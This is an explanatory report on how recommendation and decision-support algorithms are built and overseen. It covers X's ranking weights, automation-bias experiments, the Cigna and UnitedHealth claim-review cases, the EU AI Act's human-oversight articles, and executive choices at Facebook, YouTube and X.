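# Human oversight of recommendation algorithms and the accountability of executives

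## What is a recommendation algorithm, and who supervises it?

A recommendation algorithm is software that ranks items for a user or proposes a decision to an employee. Ranking software fills the feeds on TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter), and similar software chooses songs, news stories and advertisements. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this kind of selection from search, where the user types a query, and from content removal, which takes out ineligible items beforehand. Software that proposes decisions, known as decision support, is used inside organisations. For example, a bank's software processes a loan application and proposes a refusal, which a loan officer then confirms or overturns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists loans, insurance,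 job matching and medicine among the uses of recommenders.

In both settings it is hard to say who answers for the result. On a social network, software rather than an employee picks the posts each person sees, following a rule that some people wrote, others tuned and others approved for release. At the bank, the loan officer signed the decision and is therefore easy to blame, but chose neither the data nor the cut-off for refusal.

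Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 X users, published in *Nature*. Turning on "For You", the feed that X's algorithm ranks, may shift users' opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

Most large feeds work similarly. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) outlines LinkedIn's process. The system retrieves candidate posts from several sources, and a model predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions. Weights combine those predictions into one number, and business rules adjust the ranked list. More detail is public about X's feed because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026)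 traces the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to the parts that produce it.

When a user opens For You, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, through about 35 sources. Adjustable settings determine which sources run and how many posts each one contributes. The software can score only posts that a source has retrieved.

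A ranking model then estimates the probability that the viewer will like, reply to or repost each candidate, or take some other action on it. X's 2025 model predicted 15 such actions. LinkedIn's model predicts, among other actions, a "long dwell", which means the member stays on a post for more than a set number of seconds. It learns from up to 1,000 posts that the member has recently seen and how the member responded to each.

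The next step turns these probabilities into a ranking score, the number by which the software orders the posts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's version as

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight the company has attached to that action. Multiply each probability by its weight, add up the results, and put the highest total at the top. Li and Gao point out that the two ingredients differ in nature. The probabilities are forecasts, which later behaviour can prove right or wrong. The weights state how much each reaction is worth, and that is a judgment by the platform. No quantity of data will show that a reply is "really" worth five reposts.

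The algorithm then applies further multipliers. With the default settings that Bekavac and Mayer found, it multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. If that post is a reply, it multiplies the score by 0.75 again, leaving about 56% of the original.

Filters run before and after the scoring. The early filters drop duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and posts older than 48 hours. The later ones apply policy. If the company switches them on, four of these remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The published code does not define "spam" or "low quality". Finally, the software adds advertisements and account suggestions at fixed positions.

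### A worked example

X has published its weights more than once, with different values. In 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. In the list X published in August 2026, the like and repost weights were unchanged, but the reply weight had dropped to 5.

In this example, two videos compete for the top place in one person's feed. Video A is meant to provoke, and video B is a cooking lesson. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's own.

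| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with the 2023 reply weight (13.5) | Score with the August 2026 reply weight (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.61 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.27 |
| Video B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.435 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35 |

The provocation ranks above the other video under the 2023 weights and below it under the later ones. The order reverses when the reply weight passes about 7.7. The viewer, the videos and the predictions are the same in both columns. Neither video breaks a rule, so a moderator would have had nothing to remove.

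The real formula has many more terms. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), the August list gave 20 to sharing a post by copying its link, 4 to following its author and −234 to reporting it. X's developers explained that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Antipov recounts that they added this correction the day after Social Media Today presented some of the weights as points "per action" and some readers concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, that adds 0.05 to the score, while a typical chance of a report would be under 0.01% and subtract less than 0.024.

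Doubling a post's score also does not necessarily double its reach. The effect may be larger or much smaller, because reach depends on how users react and how the software then responds to those reactions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point about the 2023 release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Designers choose both the weights and the formula that combines the predicted reactions. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources, and sometimes widened it. A different formula did narrow the gap, by holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations, which take some effort. X's live feed might behave differently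 from the simulation, but the result suggests that the practice of adding reactions together deserves as much scrutiny as the weights.

### Testing and launch

Before a company releases a change, it usually runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, everyone else keeps the old one, and analysts compare the two groups. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% compared with the model it replaced. The new model later served most of the feed's traffic.

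An A/B test measures the effect of a change, but someone has to decide which effect counts as success, and that decision shapes what gets built. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes tests at Pinterest that ran for about a week with about 10 million users per group. When the engineers selected changes for engagement of every type, all six versions led users to enlarge more of the images they saw, while the number of images they saved could fall. When the engineers aimed for saves instead, saves from the part of the system under test rose by 8.4 to 10.7% per user.

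TikTok's X-Rec, a source of candidates unrelated to the network X, is a smaller example of this. Its first version raised engagement with the category of content it served by 2.4% but had no significant effect on overall engagement, according to the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026). The second version added 1.8% to engagement with that category and 0.0111% to overall engagement. TikTok launched both versions. Whoever makes the launch decision (the decision to release a new or changed algorithm to users) has to judge whether an overall gain of a hundredth of a percent matters, and whether the lack of a significant one should have stopped the first version.

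That person may also look at guardrail metrics. These are measures of harm or quality, such as the rate of user complaints, that must not worsen beyond a set limit no matter how much the main measure improves.

### Goals, design and deployment

The choices described so far fall into three groups. Goal decisions set what the algorithm should increase, through its objective, such as predicted viewing time, and the weights. Design decisions set how it does so, through the data it learns from, the safeguards, and the features, which are the facts about the post, author and viewer that go into the model. Deployment decisions cover releasing the algorithm, choosing its audience and withdrawing it.

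A company must choose the goals of its algorithm. As Stray and colleagues argue, a rule against false news does not determine which of the remaining stories to show, and a platform that stops optimising for engagement must optimise for something else. Similarly, a bank's software may predict the chance that an applicant will default, but a person has to decide how many sound borrowers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan, and set the cut-off accordingly.

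In X's software the three groups sit in different places, at least roughly. The design is mostly in the code and the models. The weights are not: Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter kept them apart from the code because it adjusted them so often. Deployment takes the form of switches, whose positions can differ from one experimental group to the next. Bekavac and Mayer could read the code for many components of the 2025 release without being able to tell whether those components were running. All 30 ranking weights in it stood at zero, since the working values came from elsewhere. (X's later release, in August 2026, supplied working weights.)

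The boundaries are not always clear. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. This was an explicit goal, a commercial preference that anyone could have read off a list. By 2025, X no longer used those multipliers, but its ranking model still took the author's paid status as an input. That status may help or hurt a post, and the code does not show by how much. The commercial preference may now be part of the trained model, or it may be gone.

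Job titles and the division of work vary between companies, but the following roles are typical. Data labellers sort examples, marking one post as spam and the next as harmless, so that software can learn the difference. They supply material for the design and follow a guide that somebody else wrote. Moderators apply a policy to individual posts that users or software have flagged, and make none of the three kinds of decision. Quality raters grade samples of the algorithm's output, and others use the grades as evidence when they change the design or consider a launch. A case worker who receives the software's proposals at a bank or a welfare office is in much the same position as a moderator. All of these people are front-line staff, who handle individual outputs and do not set the objective.

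Engineers make most design decisions and often propose ranking weights. Product managers turn a business target into something measurable, pick the metrics for the test and recommend a launch. Executives have authority over the objective, the budget and the release, whether they use it themselves or delegate it. The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the strategy, but its members seldom see the weights.

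An executive can have authority over a weight without setting it personally. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, counts four increases in the penalty for a predicted "not interested" between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. The public code does not show who approved them, and there is no need to assume that the chief executive considered each one. Some changes clearly do get senior attention. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August that the company had made the reply prediction count fifteen times as much for friends' posts after noticing that people who replied angrily were being shown more provocative posts, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

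### What "human in the loop" means

A human in the loop is a person who reviews, approves or can override an algorithm's individual outputs. A clear example is a loan officer who sees the algorithm's proposal and can reject it before it takes effect.

No person approves the rankings in a feed, and the speed and volume leave little room for anyone to do so. Hertel and colleagues mention hundreds of candidates per request, tens of thousands of requests a second and a few hundred milliseconds to respond. That comes to millions of scored posts every second. The humans in the loop of a social network are its moderators, who typically review a post after someone has flagged it, when many people may already have seen it. A moderator can remove or restrict the post, but the same weights still determine where the next one is ranked.

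Overseeing a whole system is a different job from reviewing individual outputs. The person who does it follows totals and samples, such as complaint rates, guardrail metrics and the share of refusals in each district. This person never sees most individual outputs but can notice when something has gone wrong across all of them and have the change that caused it reversed. One kind of oversight does not provide the other. A bank could have an officer review every application and still employ nobody to compare refusals across its branches. Each file might look reasonable by itself (and reviewers do miss errors even in single files), while a pattern of refusals in one neighbourhood would appear only in the totals.

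Somebody also decides whether to use the algorithm at all. A bank can keep software out of mortgage decisions, and a platform can offer a chronological feed or take a new ranking model out of service. These are deployment decisions, normally made by people much more senior than anyone in the loop. The phrase "human oversight" covers all three activities, so readers learn little from a company's announcement of human oversight unless the company specifies which one it means.

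### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose an engineer at a video app warns in writing against giving shares more weight in the recommendation algorithm, but the head of product approves the change anyway. The feed then shows teenagers far more videos of a dangerous stunt, and one teenager copies it and is hurt.

Responsibility depends on who brought about the result and could have acted otherwise. Much of it lies with the head of product. The engineers who built the change may also bear some, with a smaller share for the one who objected. The people who filmed the stunts are partly responsible too.

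Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences. The head of product is accountable if the board or a regulator can demand the reasons for the approval, and can cut pay or end the job if the reasons are poor. If nobody can demand those reasons, the head of product is still responsible for what happened but is not accountable for it. Zhao and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean that one can clearly determine how responsibility is distributed among the parties to a system. A clear record of who did what is useful, but it does not oblige anyone to explain their actions.

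Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to damages. If the law makes only the company liable, the injured teenager's family might sue it and win without the head of product owing them anything. Someone who had no part in the decision can also be accountable for it. A chief executive who joined a month after the launch may still have to explain it to a regulator.

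## Can front-line reviewers control what the algorithm does?

Reviewers can correct individual results if they have information about the case beyond the algorithm's score, time to consider it, enough competence to recognise a bad recommendation, and the authority to depart from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a practical test of authority, which is whether reviewers can override the software without harming their careers, even where the employer measures staff by how many cases they finish. Reviewers control very little of this, because the employer decides how many cases arrive each day, what the screen shows and what happens to people who disagree with the algorithm.

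### Recognising a bad recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from software. The same reviewer can make both errors, so a general warning to distrust the software may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

In an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The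 experimenters chose how often the advice would be wrong, so these results don't measure how often a hospital would encounter bad advice.

In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, the AI's feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so the feedback improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). A hospital that looked only at the average would have good reason to introduce it. But its staff would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes than they were without it, and catching mistakes is usually the reason given for involving them in the decision.

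In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect advice less than half as often as members of the public. Training may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

The widest survey of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which pools 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measure differences in standard deviations so that unlike tasks can be compared. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only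 small human checks, but the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, of mostly older kinds of AI, showed the same pattern.

The 2024 results also suggest that a reviewer helps when they are better at the task than the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the human and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 where the human was the stronger performer, but fell short of it by 0.54 where the AI was. Presumably, a stronger reviewer can tell when to ignore the software, while a weaker one will often overrule it wrongly. The paper also cites a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, doctors without it had a median of 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

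This is a problem for front-line oversight, because organisations tend to buy software for the tasks it does better than their staff. Still, average performance may not reflect a reviewer's full value. A loan officer who slightly lowers the bank's overall accuracy but stops a few disastrous refusals might be well worth employing, and most of these experiments were not designed to detect that kind of benefit.

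### Where review has helped

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) is sceptical of front-line oversight but includes a case in its favour. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to a child-protection hotline to help staff decide which ones to investigate. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff overrode those scores more often than the correct ones, even though they did not know about the fault. They had their own information, including what the caller had told them, and real discretion to use it.

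The radiologists had nothing comparable, since they and the supposed AI were judging the same image. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. They call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

The order of the steps can matter too. Green discusses "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by having them record their own judgment first. This reduces over-reliance, but it also loses some of the speed the organisation bought the software for. A less burdensome measure is to have reviewers first take a test meant to reveal unconscious bias. In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, bias fell by only 13% when participants did this, according to the trade publication HCAMag's *Human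 decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Recruiters and bankers with biased software

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) and give the detailed figures in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

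The team first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. It then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used each person's gender and nationality, and the "fair" version left them out. Next, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The professionals earned more when an applicant they had chosen performed well. The team told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

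The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the software. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one.

Even so, the software changed the overall result. Professionals without software somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair version showed no such preference, and those with the generic version were biased against women. A slight influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, was enough to produce these differences. A recruiter could truthfully say that the software had not dictated any decision, even though the group's decisions had shifted towards men.

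In this study's follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. People often cite the study as evidence that overseers put their organisation's goals before fairness, but the experiment itself didn't test this, because it gave participants no employer's policy to follow. Thirteen interviews are weak evidence for a general claim, though it would be surprising if employees behaved very differently. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override software, and said they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out, which leaves even experienced reviewers little chance to improve.

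### Seconds per case

People tend to limit the effort they put into checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether it makes automation bias worse.

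ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether each test or procedure was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

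Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 claims over two months. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for those two months. No individual doctor could have decided to review the claims properly, because the company had not employed enough doctors to do it.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that PXDX was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were denied could still have to pay for the treatment. Policyholders sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

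A social network has far more decisions to review. Suppose a platform shows its users 10 billion recommended posts a day and a reviewer spends five seconds on each (both figures are invented). The reviews would take 50 billion seconds. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, so the platform would need about 1.7 million reviewers working every day without breaks. At Cigna's pace of 1.2 seconds per review, it would still need more than 400,000.

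The platform could check each post once instead of every time it appears. If those 10 billion views came from 100 million different posts, about 17,000 reviewers could give each post five seconds, which a very large company could afford. But this would not check the recommendations themselves. A video about dieting may be harmless by itself but harmful to a teenager with an eating disorder when it is the thirtieth in a row, and a reviewer who sees only the video cannot tell whether it will do harm. Reviewing random samples of whole feeds would be more practical, but reviewers would then be supervising the system without approving what it shows each person.

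### A one per cent target

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used software called nH Predict to forecast how long older Americans would need to recover in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who strayed from it risked discipline or dismissal.

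One percent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the managers applied the target to the average of an employee's cases, the employee could give one patient two extra days only by taking about two days from others. A target like this penalises staff for using whatever authority they have on paper. They might well have more information about a patient than the software used, and enough time to consider it, but still follow the forecast.

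UnitedHealth denies that the forecast determined coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the terms of the member's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said the lawsuit over the tool has no merit.

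The patients' families who brought that suit allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. That figure is based on appeals, which patients won about nine times out of ten. By the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or about two for every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the outcome of those two appeals is weak evidence about the other 998 denials. Still, a competent manager would have treated the high reversal rate as a warning and looked into it.

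No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. The judge found that federal law overrides several of the state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) to whether it had used nH Predict in place of its physicians for the named patients. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

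By August, the two sides were arguing over a late change to UnitedHealth's defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). They had not yet settled whether the families could sue on behalf of all affected members. At the end of September, Potter confirmed that the case was still ongoing (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, 2026).

### How small errors accumulate

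Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that human review can not only fail to correct a recommendation algorithm but also make it worse. In these systems, people often judge the quality of the data or of search results, and the software learns from their judgments. Several small errors can then compound into a large failure, which Kennedy and colleagues call a cascade.

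Suppose raters who do not know a dialect well label some of its jokes as hostile. The model learns to rank similar posts lower. Fewer people see them, so fewer people like them, and the next model, trained on those reactions, predicts little interest in such posts. By then the original labels may be a tiny part of the data. A moderator who opens one of the posts will find nothing wrong with it and cannot see that thousands of others have also been ranked lower.

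The mechanism is plausible, but *Cascade!* is a position paper without new data, so it does not show how often such failures happen. Some of its evidence is also weaker than it looks. Kennedy and colleagues cite the Joint Research Centre's study for the claim that people in the loop gave "correct" oversight only about half the time. The nearest figure in that experiment is 55%, which is how often the professionals chose the applicant the software preferred. They could agree with the software and still be wrong, especially if it was biased.

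A review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility found that the company's software detected potentially violating posts in Arabic at much higher rates than in Hebrew. The likely reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Moderators could not make up for this by working carefully, because a hostile post in Hebrew was less likely to reach them. Someone with control over budgets and priorities would have had to fix it.

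### What the law asks of reviewers

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on front-line oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The promise of oversight also makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, since its vendor and the agency can point to the person who will supposedly catch the errors. When the algorithm fails, the blame moves from the leaders who chose it to the staff who used it, who become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

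Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve both through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. It is less clear who would give that approval for a private company.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a similar mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the software, add a person to make up for it, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues prefer the approach that regulators take to railways and nuclear reactors, where the rules cover the equipment, staff working conditions and the organisation together. Their example of what to avoid was the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act.

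The final Act is more specific. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, such as a bank that has bought lending software, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support those people, and to monitor how the system performs.

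These articles cover three of the four conditions (information, competence and authority) but not the fourth, time. The Act sets no minimum time and no maximum caseload, though one could argue that oversight at 1.2 seconds per case is not "effective", or that "support" includes a manageable workload.

It is also hard to check whether oversight is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. A checklist might cover whether they have had training, know about over-reliance and have a stop button. Testing takes experiments and much more work. Many of the radiologists who followed bad advice would probably have passed the checklist. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a person who must approve every decision but does so without real judgment does not count as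 an overseer under Article 14.

The Act also gives overseers the task of protecting fundamental rights, which takes more than spotting inaccurate predictions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software that meets its provider's statistical measure of fairness. The employer's overseer would not be bound by that measure and would have to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. This would be difficult for a recruiter with many applications to review.

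These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Annex III includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, selects job applicants or helps authorities decide who receives public benefits. Some of this software is exempt, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. For health insurance, the annex covers risk assessment and pricing, and it is not obvious that these include a private insurer's forecast of how long a patient should stay in a nursing home.

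Most feeds are not on the list. A ranking algorithm that targets job advertisements can count as high-risk, and so can a system intended to influence how people vote. An ordinary social media feed is not intended for either purpose, even if it affects its users' political opinions. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not require TikTok or X to appoint anyone to oversee the ranking of their main feeds.

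## Which decisions about recommendation algorithms do executives make?

Executives mainly decide what a recommendation algorithm should increase. They also settle disputes over changes that would make a feed less harmful but reduce that increase. They rarely seem to choose individual weights, although Elon Musk reportedly demanded a boost for his own posts.

Outsiders know about these decisions from leaked documents, a management book, journalists' reports and, since February 2026, sworn testimony in trials against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

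### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the goal of the teams that build Facebook would change from showing people relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and relatives. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. A few weeks later he told investors that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed at the time, explained the new ranking to the public.

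Employees then had to express "meaningful" in numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported the point values in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a substantial comment for 30, before adjustments for how close the poster and the person responding were. Zuckerberg chose the goal, but nothing published shows that he chose these numbers.

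Facebook said the change was good for its users' well-being. According to the Journal, the company was also worried that people had commented and posted less during 2017. Both motives may have been genuine, but the second would help explain why its leaders were later reluctant to give up any of the gains.

Researchers inside Facebook soon warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. One memo described misinformation and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more attacks on opponents because those posts now reached more people. One Polish party's staff estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

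In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg. One was to stop favouring posts that the algorithm expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook already did this for posts about civic and health topics, and Stepanov's team wanted to go further. Stepanov wrote to colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. If the note is accurate, he knew about the problem, was offered a remedy and set the condition for using it. However, the note is one employee's summary of a meeting and may leave out some of his reasons.

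Facebook replied that any algorithm can promote objectionable material and that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Later experiments partly support the company. Guess and colleagues, working with Meta during the 2020 US election, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. They reported in *Science* (2023) that these users saw less material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, and they knew less about the news. However, an experiment of this kind changes what a sample of users sees while the politicians they follow keep posting for everyone else, so it cannot show whether Polish parties would have been more civil under a different ranking.

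Some remedies don't reduce user activity. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero the year before. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active. Engineers can probably settle a change like this among themselves. Stepanov's proposal risked lowering the company's main measure, so it needed approval from someone with authority over that measure.

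### YouTube's billion hours

In 2012 YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. Susan Wojcicki kept the goal after she became chief executive in 2014, and YouTube reached it in October 2016. She and the engineer Cristos Goodrow give this account in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

Goodrow had argued that the algorithm should aim for viewing time rather than clicks, because people click on misleading titles and then leave. Some colleagues at Google objected because they thought YouTube should work like a search engine, which succeeds when users find what they want and go away. Goodrow's argument was reasonable, and the new measure probably made some kinds of clickbait less profitable.

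Goodrow recalls that YouTube stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos, including one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a cooking pot. Viewing time fell by half a percent within weeks. The team kept the change despite its goal of increasing viewing time, and viewing recovered within months.

In April 2019, Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg that more than 20 current and former YouTube employees said managers had set aside warnings about extreme and false videos while pursuing growth. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who left in 2016, had proposed leaving videos that nearly broke the rules on the site but no longer recommending them. YouTube turned the idea down, then announced a similar policy in January 2019. Bergen's report does not establish that Wojcicki personally rejected the proposal.

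YouTube answered that it had made these problems its main focus for the previous two years and that it now also measured viewers' satisfaction. It is unclear how much harm its recommendations did. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked what a sample of Americans watched in 2020 and found that recommendations rarely led people to extremist channels unless they already followed such channels. But YouTube had changed its recommendations by then, so the study provides little evidence about the years when the company was trying to reach the billion hours.

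### A boost for Elon Musk's posts

During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by President Biden drew about 29 million views on Twitter, now X. A similar post by Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier, drew about 9 million. According to the newsletter Platformer, Musk flew to San Francisco and demanded an explanation, and about 80 engineers worked through the night. They exempted his posts from the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000, a factor they later reduced.

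Platformer had reported a few days earlier that an engineer told Musk the public was losing interest in him and showed him search data as evidence. Musk fired the engineer. The firing may be why there are no reports of anyone objecting to the boost.

Musk called the reports of a boost false and said that his views and likes over six months, relative to his follower count, didn't support them. Platformer relied on unnamed employees and internal messages, so this case is less certain than Facebook's. When the company published part of its code that March, readers found a label that marked Musk's posts. Engineers said they used it only to gather statistics, and the company removed it.

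If the story is true, the chain of command was unusually short, and within a day or so engineers had changed the ranking to produce the result the owner wanted. Based on the earlier worked example of X's weights, a factor of 1,000 would put almost any post at the top of almost any feed.

### The Los Angeles trial

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, sued Meta and YouTube. According to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (2026), she claims in her lawsuit that she began using social media at six and that features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and beauty filters hooked her and worsened her depression.

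Zuckerberg testified on 18 February 2026. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out aims to raise the time people spent by double-digit percentages (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In one, the goal for 2016 was 12%, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Grilled On Usage Goals and Underage Users At California Trial*. Zuckerberg agreed that he used to give teams such goals but said he had stopped because it was not the best approach. He strongly disagreed that his earlier testimony had been inaccurate.

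Lanier's side also pointed to internal "milestones" for raising average use above 40 minutes a day. Quartz reports that Zuckerberg disputed the wording and denied trying to maximise time spent. The word alone does not show whether the milestones were forecasts or worked much like goals, as they could if managers had to explain missing them.

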